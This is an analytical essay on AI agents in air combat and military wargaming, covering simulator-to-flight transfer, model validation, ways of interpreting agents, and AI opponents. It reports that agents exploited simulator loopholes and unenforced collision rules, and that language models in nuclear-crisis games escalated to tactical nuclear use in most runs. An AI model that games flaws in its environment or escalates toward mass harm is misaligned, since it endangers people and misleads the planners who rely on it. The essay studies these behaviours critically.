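Air combat is a rare case in which a game-winning AI later had to work in a real machine. Heron Systems' agent, Falco, beat an F-16 instructor pilot 5–0 at the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a competing team's account, describes the simulator as "high-fidelity". The simulator modeled how an F-16 flies in detail, but it modeled other parts of the fight much more crudely.

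Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* explained that Falco always knew the exact state of both aircraft. Falco also didn't have to fire a gun, because each side did damage by keeping the other inside an imaginary cone, one degree wide and 3,000 feet long. The cone was only about 50 feet across at its far end, so with real sensors, an error of a few tens of feet in the opponent's position could turn a hit into a miss. Banger's headset displayed matching information, but Banger had to read it and react. On the other hand, Banger sat in a chair and did not feel the strong forces of hard turns.

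Falco won mainly with very accurate shots as the two aircraft flew at each other. Training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of another aircraft and restrict head-on gunshots. The simulation did not enforce either rule, and both sides routinely broke them. Banger thought that years under these rules had built habits the AI could exploit. The rules would not apply in a real war, so Falco's tactic might be an advantage there if its owner accepted the risk of collision.

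DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, moved agents into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 with a safety pilot on board. The first flights, in December 2022, used simulated opponents and simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results. Edwards Air Force Base, where the aircraft flew, reported that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights by September 2023. Some of those changes may have been improvements unrelated to faults in the simulator, so the number does not measure how inaccurate the simulator was. But engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, so the flights do not show that an agent that wins in simulation can win in a real aircraft without changes.

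The engineers also had to add rules that the game had left out. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, from a defence news site, describes "safety trips", software limits meant to prevent collisions and other dangerous actions. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, which is fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. The agents broke none of the training rules. The Washington Times (2024) noted that neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won. The flights are therefore good evidence that a learning agent can manoeuvre safely near a human pilot, but they don't show that Falco's superiority in the simulator carried over to real aircraft.

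For some time the tests remained simpler than combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A still lacked real-world sensors and uncooperative adversaries. But in April 2026, agents on the X-62A used data from a real infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying another F-16, a standard aircraft with an added autonomy kit, whose pilot could switch between human and AI control.

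Mock dogfights within visual range are now routine for AI, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. But *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) notes that most air combat now takes place beyond visual range. Those fights involve missiles and uncertain sensor tracks, and DARPA is preparing to test teams of aircraft in them. James Valpiani, the general who ran the programme until July, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it.

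Flying skill transferred to a real aircraft after a lot of engineering and test flights that exposed the simulator's mistakes. An agent that plans campaigns could not be tested this way, because a staff cannot fight the same war 21 times and correct the software in between. DARPA's Tim Grayson said in 2020 that the agency had chosen dogfighting because it is a closed problem that an algorithm can learn well. Grayson thought machines were still a long way from handling battle management.

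### Speed, precision and coordination

Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, draws a more hopeful lesson from games. Scharre accepts that the tactics of Go or StarCraft will not work on a battlefield, but expects the general strengths AI has shown across games to carry over, including speed, precision, coordination and constant attention to the whole board. OpenAI Five, for example, coordinated its attacks better than human teams at Dota 2, even with a 200-millisecond delay to match human reactions. On this view, a simulation can be wrong about many details and still show what machines are good at. China's armed forces seem to have reasoned similarly. Black and Darken report that the Chinese military took AlphaGo's victory and AI's successes in poker as proof that AI could be applied to wargaming.

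The argument is convincing for tasks in which the machine itself acts. Falco's skill at aiming was real, and an air force that can give it accurate enough data will want it. The same strengths are less useful to a staff that needs advice. RAND scored the tempo of command well below that of games, and a headquarters that takes two days to agree on a plan gains little from an adviser that answers in a second instead of an hour. Speed would matter more if staffs had to replan during the fighting, as Walsh and colleagues expect they would against a strong opponent.

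Scharre also gives evidence that skill in a game does not transfer easily. The final version of OpenAI's Dota 2 program won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 online games, but the researchers had to perform what they called "surgery" on the program whenever the game's makers changed it, for instance by adding a character or an item. In one match the audience chose a poor set of characters for the AI side, which kept to its familiar tactics and played badly. A fully general skill at coordination should have survived the new line-up better. Scharre expects this brittleness to be a serious handicap in war, where the enemy can do things that were not in the system's training, and therefore recommends much more experimentation before relying on such systems.

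### Checking the model

*Validation* means comparing a model with evidence from the real system to see whether it is accurate enough for a particular use. It works best for physics. Engineers can fly the X-62A and compare its turns with the simulator's. Compton and colleagues think models are well suited to working out which sensors can detect which targets. According to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), the closer an aircraft simulation is to the real equipment, the more of the agent's learning carries over.

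Models of enemy decisions are much harder to validate, because wars are few and each is different. Davis and Blumenthal doubted that "validation" was the right word for models of war, since it suggests more certainty than anyone can have. They noted that the raw ratio of forces has historically had no relationship to who won. Models that add terrain, training and preparation fit the record better, but some of those values may be unknown until after the battle, so a model that explains a past defeat can still predict the next battle poorly.

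*Sensitivity analysis* means changing the model's inputs to see whether the recommended plan still works. In the attrition example, Blue wins under the square law with 14 units to spare, but small changes reverse the result. If each Red group has 71 units instead of 70, Blue loses, because 100² is less than 71² + 71². Blue also loses if Red's units are just over 2 per cent more effective than its own. An analyst can also vary the law itself by assuming that Bⁿ − Rⁿ stays constant, where *n* is 2 for the square law and 1 for the linear law. The plan then works only if *n* is above about 1.94, so even a small element of unaimed fire would defeat it. Commanders ought to see these limits alongside any prediction that the plan will win.

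The same test applies to scores. If a small change in the penalty for delay changes the best plan, the staff should go back to the commander and ask how much delay matters. Davis (2010), in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, argues that analysts need to take uncertainty seriously from the start and include "soft factors", even when critics think this makes the work less rigorous. A model that leaves out morale still makes an assumption about it, and analysts cannot vary morale in the model to test that assumption. Some Air Force planning trials similarly left out the weather.

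A third remedy is to test the plan in several models with different structures. Fighting both Red groups succeeds under Lanchester's square law but fails under his linear law. Attacking one group and then stopping to reassess wins the first fight under both. Blue can also use the number of its survivors to judge which law fits better, since 71 would suggest that the square law is about right and 30 would suggest the linear one. If Blue can stop after the first fight, this more cautious plan gives up the chance of a quick victory but doesn't depend on guessing which law applies.

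Agreement among several models is less reassuring if they share the same mistake. Davis and Blumenthal found that military organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. Agreement between two such models is hardly independent evidence. Comparing a detailed model with a simple one is difficult too, and the National Academies noted that very few military researchers had tried to relate the two rigorously. A staff may learn most by asking people who distrust a model to build a rival one, then examining the plans on which the two disagree.

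## Getting usable insight from a strong player

Even if a military staff has an agent that wins and a simulation it trusts, the agent's policy only gives a move for each board. When Blue's infantry is two hexagons from a bridge, for example, it returns "move north-east". The operations officer wants to know why the unit should go there, what it should do if the bridge is down, and how strong the enemy would have to be before waiting became the better choice. Someone can remove the bridge from the board and see which move the agent makes. Finding the enemy strength at which the agent's choice changes takes many such queries, and none of them returns a reason. Analysts have to infer the reasons from the agent's behaviour, and every method they have for doing so can mislead them.

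### What wargames are for

Some wargamers object to using AI players at all. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) describe wargames as a way to study human judgement under uncertainty and pressure. The aim is to learn how and why players reach their decisions, such as which intelligence they discount or whether working in a team makes them more aggressive, so facilitators debrief them afterwards. This is especially valuable for nuclear strategy, because there has never been a nuclear war between states to study. Panda and Reddie think that treating a wargame as a search for the best strategy is a "category error". They say that the results of games between language models are evidence about language models.

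The concept paper *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where "Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better"?* (2024) similarly treats wargames as thought experiments, so a losing decision can be as informative as a winning one, provided it reflects how the player understood the situation. An agent's win rate would then have little to do with the purpose of the game. But the paper also notes that two people can make the same decision for quite different reasons, so even human decisions are only weak evidence of what players were thinking.

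The paper was a response to Knack and Powell's 2023 report on AI in wargaming for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The last of that report's four main recommendations was to research how wargames produce knowledge, so that AI tools would "augment rather than add uncertainty to the validity of wargaming outputs". The concept paper proposes using AI to design games and analyse players' decisions, and leaving the decisions to people. Panda and Reddie would also let language models write scenarios, help players think through an adversary's responses, and search transcripts for moments when players' stated reasons did not match what they did. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a first experiment, in November 2025, on whether people and AI can work together in a wargame.

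Whether the objection holds depends on what the game's sponsor wants to know. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, distinguishes four uses of wargames. Planned force tests can involve hundreds of people and examine a whole campaign, including its logistics and diplomacy. Plan variation tests replay one scenario to study its turning points. Procurement games compare a few pieces of equipment under tight controls. Concept and force development games explore what a new capability, such as a driverless vehicle, makes possible. Goodman and colleagues consider this last kind particularly suitable for AI, because its purpose is to find unexpected tactics and the agent doesn't have to follow doctrine or behave like a person.

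Panda and Reddie's objection has little force there. If driverless vehicles can get through a simulated minefield by a route that nobody had considered, it makes no difference whether an officer or an agent found it. But a game between agents can't show how a human enemy would react to seeing the vehicles on that route. An agent can therefore suggest new tactics to try, but officers still have to play the promising ones against people.

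### Watching games and counting results

The simplest way to learn from a trained agent is to watch it play. An experienced analyst may recognise a feint or an ambush and can describe it in terms other officers understand. Analysts can also spot behaviour that makes sense only in a game. Goodman and colleagues warn of the "last turn effect", in which players stake everything on the final turn because nothing afterwards counts. They think AI agents are particularly prone to it. If Blue abandons its defences in the last phase, an analyst can recognise this effect and avoid recommending the same move to a brigade.

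However, observers tend to notice what they already have words for. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) criticizes earlier attempts to learn from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, because people who studied its games by hand still interpreted them through human ideas about chess. Observers can miss weaknesses in the same way. Go players studied with KataGo for years without noticing that it could lose a large ring of stones.

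Counting results over many games reveals events too rare to see by watching a few. Goodman and colleagues give the example of a lucky missile that sinks Blue's only aircraft carrier early in 2 to 5 per cent of games. If the true rate is 3 per cent, someone who watches 20 games has a 46 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. It takes 99 games to raise that chance to 95 per cent, and about 1,100 to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. A simulation without human players can easily run that many, but it has to record what happened during each game as well as who won.

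Counts can show a pattern but not its cause. Suppose Blue loses 70 per cent of the games in which it commits its reserve early and 40 per cent of the others. Committing early may cause some of those losses, or the agent may commit early only when it is already losing. To find out, an analyst can copy the game at the moment of decision, force the agent to commit the reserve in one copy and hold it in the other, and play both out many times. This requires a simulation that can save a position and restart from it. Goodman and colleagues recommend building that ability into new wargames, since adding it to old ones can be difficult.

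### Questioning the agent's choices

Some agents keep more information about a decision than the move they make. Analysts record every action the agent considered and how it rated each one, a method Goodman and colleagues call *plan interrogation*. Many agents estimate Q(*s*, *a*), the total future reward expected after taking action *a* in state *s*. Others use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible moves and replies and mostly explores the branches that look best. The number of times the search visited a move then shows how strongly it favoured that move.

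Suppose the agent values a northern crossing at 62 points, a southern crossing at 61 and waiting at 35. It recommends going north, but it is more useful to know that the two crossings are almost equal and that waiting is much worse. If the agent uses search, the analyst can also read the sequence of moves it predicts after each choice. Perhaps the northern crossing leads to a short fight with heavy losses, and the southern one to a long march with few losses. Goodman and colleagues regard choices between options with similar values but very different consequences as the critical decisions in a game, and these are also the decisions a commander would most want to make personally.

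These values are only the agent's estimates. KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning were above 99 per cent in games it was about to lose. The predicted enemy moves may also be wrong, since a program that learned by self-play usually predicts moves as if its opponent played the way it does. A value of 62 shows how large the northern crossing's advantage is but does not explain it.

*Feature perturbation* gets closer to a reason. The analyst changes one input and checks whether the decision changes. Goodman and colleagues ask whether an AI attacked a ship because of a particular weapon it thought was on board. If *s* is the original state and *s*′ is the same state without the weapon, the effect is

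π(*s*, attack) − π(*s*′, attack)

If the probability of attacking falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the weapon strongly affected the decision. An analyst can also raise the enemy's strength step by step until the agent prefers to wait, which answers the operations officer's third question. Repeating the test for every input produces a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of the board that most affect the decision.

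The test can miss inputs that matter when one can substitute for another. If the ship carries two weapons and either would be enough to make the agent attack, removing them one at a time changes nothing, which wrongly suggests that neither matters. Other changes produce impossible boards, such as one where a unit stands on a bridge that has been removed, and the network's response to these may be meaningless. Schut and colleagues add that saliency maps can be plainly wrong, and that people tend to read their own ideas into them. Each map also covers only one decision, so the maps rarely give a staff a principle it can use elsewhere.

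Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, use perturbation to study a whole position. They place a stone on a random empty point and record how KataGo's forecast of who will own each part of the board changes. After many trials, they can tell which groups of stones and disputed areas depend on each other, because the forecasts for linked ones shift together. They put the strengths of these links into a matrix and use its largest eigenvalue, λ₁, to measure "strategic tension". A player can settle each local fight separately when λ₁ is low, but a single move may affect several fights at once when it is high.

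A similar measure could show a headquarters which decisions it can safely delegate and which it has to coordinate, though nobody seems to have tried this. It would describe the situation without recommending an action, because high tension isn't a sign of good play. Random moves produce the highest tension for most of a game, and beginners' games have more tension than masters' games.

### Searching for several good plans

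Analysts can give a commander alternatives by running a search that keeps several different plans. One approach, *multi-objective optimisation*, scores each goal separately and keeps every plan on the *Pareto front*. A plan is on the front if no other plan is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. In the earlier example of capturing a town, the one-day assault, the four-day siege and the cross-border bombing are all on the front, because each beats the others on days, losses or escalation. A five-day siege that lost 11 units would drop out, since the four-day siege is faster and loses only 10. The commander can then see the choices before anyone has to decide how many more casualties to accept to finish a day sooner.

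*MAP-Elites* searches for plans that behave differently from one another. The analyst chooses some features of behaviour, such as how far units move and how much fuel they use, and divides each into ranges to make a grid. The program generates a plan, simulates it, and finds the cell that matches its behaviour in the simulation. If that cell is empty or contains a plan with a lower score, the program stores the new plan there. It then makes random changes to plans already in the grid and repeats the process thousands of times. At the end, the staff can see the best plan found for low movement and low fuel use, the best for high movement and low fuel use, and so on.

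The plans differ only in the ways the analyst thought to measure. If the grid records only movement and fuel, an ordinary plan with similar values for both may replace a plan based on deception. If the simulation has random results, a poor plan can also hold a cell because of one lucky run, so the analyst should simulate the finalists again before showing them to anyone.

Some of the finalists may also be near-copies of each other. *Nash averaging* plays them against one another and uses game theory to pick a small group that captures the real differences between them. It also prevents a weak player from looking strong just by beating many versions of the same bad opponent.

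Goodman and colleagues consider explanations desirable for wargaming AI but not essential. That is reasonable when analysts want ideas to test, since they can judge a tactic by trying it. Contrasting plans also partly serve as an explanation, because comparing the siege with the assault shows the benefit of the extra three days. Treating explanations as optional is less reasonable for a commander who has to act on a plan before anyone can try it.

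### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Experts already know much of what a strong player learns. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found many human chess concepts in the program's network, although it had never seen a human game. In Go, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) found that self-taught programs had rediscovered human openings and suggested some innovations. Professional staff gain little from hearing their own doctrine repeated, so the useful part of an agent's knowledge is what they don't already know. Schut and colleagues tried to find that part in AlphaZero and teach it to some of the world's best chess players.

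They began with the network's internal activations, the long list of numbers, **z**, that it calculates for each position. They represented a concept as another list, **v**, and measured how strongly it was present by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, written **v**·**z**. AlphaZero's search supplies a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. If a concept helps to explain the preference, it should be at least as strong along the preferred line at every step *t*:

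**v**·**z**ₜ(preferred) ≥ **v**·**z**ₜ(inferior)

Schut and colleagues looked for a **v** that met these conditions and had few non-zero entries, so that it would contain little irrelevant information. They reversed the inequality for concepts that a good plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

This produced many candidates, most of them useless or already known. To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then checked whether each remaining concept was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which eliminated 27.1 per cent of those. Fewer than 2 candidates in 100 passed both tests.

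Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a three-stage experiment. Each first attempted a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but without names or explanations for the concepts. Finally they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

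| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move beside Black's king, and only then retreated it to that square. The detour takes an extra bishop move, but the displaced pawn leaves the king exposed, which later lets White give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster could therefore see exactly which feature of the position made the plan work, and a staff officer wants to know the same thing about a plan for a night crossing.

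The improvement is large, but the evidence for it is thin. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. Treating the 13 concepts as separate observations gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is probably real but much less certain than reported. The experiment also had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves, but think players at this level do so anyway. A second group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions would have shown how much of the gain came from the concepts. Matching AlphaZero counted as success, so the study doesn't show whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

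Even so, this is the best evidence that people can learn something new from a superhuman player's internal representations. A staff could copy the method by showing officers a dozen situations with the agent's preferred course of action in each, then testing the officers on new situations. The officers would need to be good enough to see what the examples have in common, and the simulation would have to be one in which the idea is true. They might still struggle to explain the idea to others. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, although the grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans.

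### How professional Go changed

The grandmasters had researchers to select their lessons. Professional Go players had to learn from superhuman programs mostly by themselves, and their games provide a much larger body of evidence. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after both. The quality of the human move was

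100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

with both win rates in per cent. A move that costs the player 3 percentage points therefore scores 97. They examined only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI.

The quality of human Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017. Play also became more original. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before, and found that it began to come earlier. Before 2016, these novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to about 0.1 points.

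The study's title gives novelty more credit than these figures support. Each game has only one novel move, so in a full 60-move record it accounts directly for about 3 per cent of the total improvement. Novel moves may also have helped by leading to positions that players handled better, but the analysis doesn't show that they did. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

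The researchers also tested whether players had just memorised the computer's moves. The roughly 60 per cent of human moves that didn't match KataGo's choice improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although almost every game had left known sequences by then, as did replies to opponents who had just departed from the computer's line. When the researchers added 600,000 AI moves to the historical record, so that a move copied from a program would be less likely to count as new, the rise in novelty hardly changed. Players had evidently learned something they could apply in unfamiliar positions.

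Players also copied the AI to some extent. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, point to a steep rise in agreement between human and AI moves from 2017, when a program of this kind became publicly available. The timing suggests that players gained more from being able to query a program than from hearing that one had won. A player can enter any position, try a different move and see how the estimated win rate changes, which amounts to plan interrogation with an expert asking the questions.

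All professionals lived through the same change, so there is no comparison group, and Shin and colleagues could not tell who had trained with AI. They also used KataGo to rate the play, so if players had adopted its habits, including its mistakes, it would rate those mistakes as improvements. KataGo is so much stronger than people that most of the measured gain is probably real, but it can misjudge rings of stones, so its ratings aren't always right.

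Changes in strategic tension also make the dates less clear. Cerioli and colleagues calculated it for professional games from 1980 to 2026. It was fairly steady until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. The early part of the rise coincided with the first Go programs to use Monte Carlo tree search, which were much weaker than AlphaGo. Either players learned from programs that could not yet beat them, or something else was already changing the game. Tension doesn't measure quality, so this doesn't contradict the improvement that Shin and colleagues found. It is, however, a reason not to credit AlphaGo with every change in modern Go.

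Go players had another advantage that a military staff lacks, because the program they learned from played exactly their game and they could test its ideas in their next match.

### Players that give reasons

A language model can play a wargame in words and explain each decision in terms that a staff officer can understand without any knowledge of neural networks. This may not solve the problem of extracting insight, because the model produces its explanation in the same way as the rest of its text, and a plausible reason need not be the one that determined the choice. People's stated reasons can also differ from their real ones, which is why Panda and Reddie want to compare what human players say with what they do.

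Analysts can check a model's stated reason for an action by changing the scenario. If the stated reason for firing is that Red had moved its missiles, they can delete that move and run the game again many times. If the model fires just as often, the move was not the reason, or at least not the only one.

Recent experiments with nuclear crises show how hard it is to explain these models' behaviour. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading models play each other in 21 match-ups. Before each action, the models had to reflect on the situation and forecast the other side's actions, so the games produced plenty of written reasoning. According to Panda and Reddie, one side or the other used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. They suspect that the training text is the cause. Writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, but contains much less about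 accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and franker private discussions rarely reach the training data.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar results from their own game, in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one of the states, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

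League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the game's goals rather than the models' disposition, but they say they can't be sure. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since their players initially had no set goals and could write any move instead of choosing from a menu. They ran each version only a few times. If the true rate of nuclear use were 95 per cent, the chance of even three peaceful games in a row would be 1 in 8,000, so something about the new set-up almost certainly mattered. But three peaceful games would also be consistent with a rate as high as 63 per cent, so they would not show that the models are safe without a goal.

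A larger experiment could separate the two differences. Researchers would run four versions of the game, with or without a set goal and with either a menu or free choice, and play each one many times with several models. If nuclear use was higher with a set goal in both formats, that would support League and Dawson's explanation. It would not rule out Panda and Reddie's, because an instruction to win a dispute may bring out the escalatory reasoning in the training text. To test that, researchers would have to keep the game the same and change the training, for example by adding more material on de-escalation.

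If the goal alone causes this tendency, people who ask such a model for advice in a crisis can reduce the risk by changing the model's instructions. But if the tendency comes from training, it could affect the model's advice even when nobody has told it to win.

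## Using a strong player as an opponent

An opponent can be useful without explaining its moves. In the attrition example, Blue planned to fight two Red groups one after the other. If an agent playing Red marches the second group to join the first, Blue loses. Blue's planners can learn from that defeat because the replay shows the second group moving.

Playing strength also counts for more in an opponent than in an adviser. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for Blue's average result when Blue follows plan *x* and Red replies with *y*. The result that Blue can rely on is the worst one:

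v(x) = the lowest u(x, y) over all of Red's replies y

Any reply that the agent playing Red finds gives Blue a result of v(*x*) or better. A loss for Blue therefore proves that the plan can fail, at least in the simulation, but a win may mean only that Red missed the right reply. The better Red plays, the stronger the evidence a win provides for the plan. The attack on KataGo applied the same principle to a program instead of a plan.

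### What each kind of opponent needs

An armed force might use an AI opponent to train its people, find weaknesses in a plan, or represent a particular adversary. An agent that suits one purpose may be poor at another.

For training, the opponent should punish mistakes but still lose sometimes, since trainees who lose every game can't tell their better decisions from their worse ones. It should also vary its play, or trainees will learn to exploit its habits. Officers who play against an AI still have to do the thinking, which avoids a common objection to AI advice. NTSA's *Marine Wargames Blending AI with Human Thinking* (2023) quotes Mainz, speaking for an earlier Marine system, as saying that an AI that tells officers how to win "doesn't help us become better thinkers".

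To test a plan, a staff needs the strongest and least scrupulous opponent available, and a simulation with few errors for that opponent to exploit. Iain McNeil, whose company publishes the wargame Command, raised the problem of such errors when DARPA's Gamebreaker project used the game. In ASDNews' *NOC Awarded DARPA Gamebreaker Contract* (2020), he wondered whether the AI would find "loopholes" or strategies that would work in the real world. Finding a loophole helps the publisher, who can fix it, but a staff that changes its plan because of one makes the plan worse.

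An opponent meant to represent a particular adversary needs that adversary's goals, information and habits, including bad habits. Extra playing strength can make it less accurate. If the real enemy commander would have left a second group of forces in place, an agent that always brings that group forward plays better but predicts the commander's decision incorrectly.

### The Mindgame tournament

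The US Marine Corps is now trying out a strong AI opponent on a larger scale. Its online Mindgame tournament runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 (Harper, 2026, *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*). Service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to play against an AI in scenarios with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The official announcement calls the event a step towards "integrating Super Intelligence into wargaming". "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, not a claim about this agent's strength.

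The tournament uses Command Professional Edition, the military version of McNeil's game. Marine Corps University, which hosts the tournament, describes the game as a simulation of engagements from the end of the Second World War to the near future, mainly at the tactical and operational levels. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory has used it since January 2020 to produce data for decisions about force design, according to Marine Corps Gazette's *Wargaming with Command Professional Edition* (2021).

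Strategy Robot, the company that built the agent, grew out of poker research. Tuomas Sandholm led the Carnegie Mellon University team behind Libratus, a program that beat leading professionals at no-limit Texas hold 'em. He then founded the company to adapt the technology for government, and it won a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million, according to CNAS (2019). According to the summary of a later Air Force contract, published by HigherGov, most military settings are games of imperfect information, but planners do not treat them that way. Poker is a reasonable place to start because a good player has to act well without seeing the opponent's hand or giving away their own.

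The Marine Corps says the agent doesn't follow a script and adjusts its strategy during the game. After a game, players can discuss it with a language model that uses the game data to identify strengths and weaknesses. This partly makes up for the agent not explaining its play, but the language model must infer from the data why a player lost, and it can be wrong.

No results had appeared by 5 December. When they do, the agent's win-loss record will show how well it plays against the people who entered, in these scenarios. It will be evidence of superhuman play only if the strongest Command players take part and both sides of each scenario get a fair test. The second condition matters because a carrier group that starts with twice as many missiles should win often regardless of who commands it.

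Four months of play could also reveal weaknesses. If one player finds a trick that beats the agent and others copy it, as happened with the ring attack in Go, the record will include a run of human wins. Four months would test the agent more thoroughly than Niemeijer's three weeks against Ataraxos, provided the developers do not change the agent between rounds. If they do, the totals will combine the results of several agents.

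The record cannot show that anyone has become a better commander, because people who win more in March than in December may just have learned how the agent plays or how the software works. Major Matthew Evers, whose team won the Marines' 2025 wargaming tournament, said in *III MSB Marine Brings Home Wargaming Award* (DVIDS, 2025) that wargaming is about understanding "why the model is presented in the way you're seeing it". That understanding helps players win tournaments, so wins partly measure knowledge of the model.

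### Optimal and human-like opponents

The value of practising against the strongest possible player depends on how real opponents behave. Suppose Blue can attack directly and score 50 whatever Red does, or use a feint that scores 80 if Red falls for it and 20 if Red does not. An optimal Red never falls for the feint, so Blue learns to attack directly. But if a human commander would fall for it with probability *p*, the feint's expected score is 80*p* + 20(1 − *p*), which is above 50 whenever *p* is more than one half. Officers who train only against an optimal opponent may therefore give up on deception that would work against people, though they will rely on it too much if they train against a gullible one.

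Chess players had this problem long before armed forces did. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) write in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* that engines became less enjoyable and less instructive to play against as they grew stronger. The usual remedy is to limit how many moves ahead the engine can search. To find out whether this makes an engine play more like a human, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested how well 15 versions of the engine Stockfish, each with a different search limit, predicted people's moves in online games. The strongest versions predicted moves best at almost every skill level, even for players far weaker than the engine. Limiting the search made Stockfish play worse without making it play like a weak human.

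Maia uses the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero but learns from human games instead of self-play, and it chooses its move without searching ahead. It has nine versions, one for each 100-point band of ratings from 1100 to 1900. In tests on about half a million positions from each band, Maia matched the human move 46 per cent of the time in its worst pairing of version and band, and just over half the time in its best. Even the worst result was roughly as good as the best for any of the ordinary engines. Each version was most accurate near the rating it had trained on, so a coach could choose an opponent that makes the mistakes typical of a given level. A separate network predicted when a player was about to blunder, which would help a trainer pick positions for practice.

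Later work has improved on these results. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine versions with a single model that accounts for the players' skill and predicts moves more accurately. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25 per cent improvement from modelling how players think, which Maia does not do explicitly.

Matching half the moves is impressive, but if each prediction had an even chance of being right, five in a row would all be right only 3 per cent of the time. Maia is therefore a poor guide to how one game will go. A sparring partner doesn't need to be that exact, since two people of equal skill often choose different moves in the same position. A fairer measure is *perplexity*, which *Maia-2* also uses:

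perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the move the person played. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves. Lower perplexity is better, and giving the human move a high probability improves the score even when the model ranked another move first.

Maia could learn from an archive that grows by more than a million games a day, but there is no archive of similar size for decisions by Chinese theatre commanders.

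### Air Force and Chinese plans

The US Air Force wants AI on both sides of its wargames. Preparing a wargame currently takes six months to a year, and playing it can take weeks, according to Thomas Lawhead, a senior strategy official quoted in *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming* (Heckmann, 2026). Lawhead called the result a "Monte Carlo" of one, meaning a single run of a game that analysts would like to repeat many times with different luck and choices.

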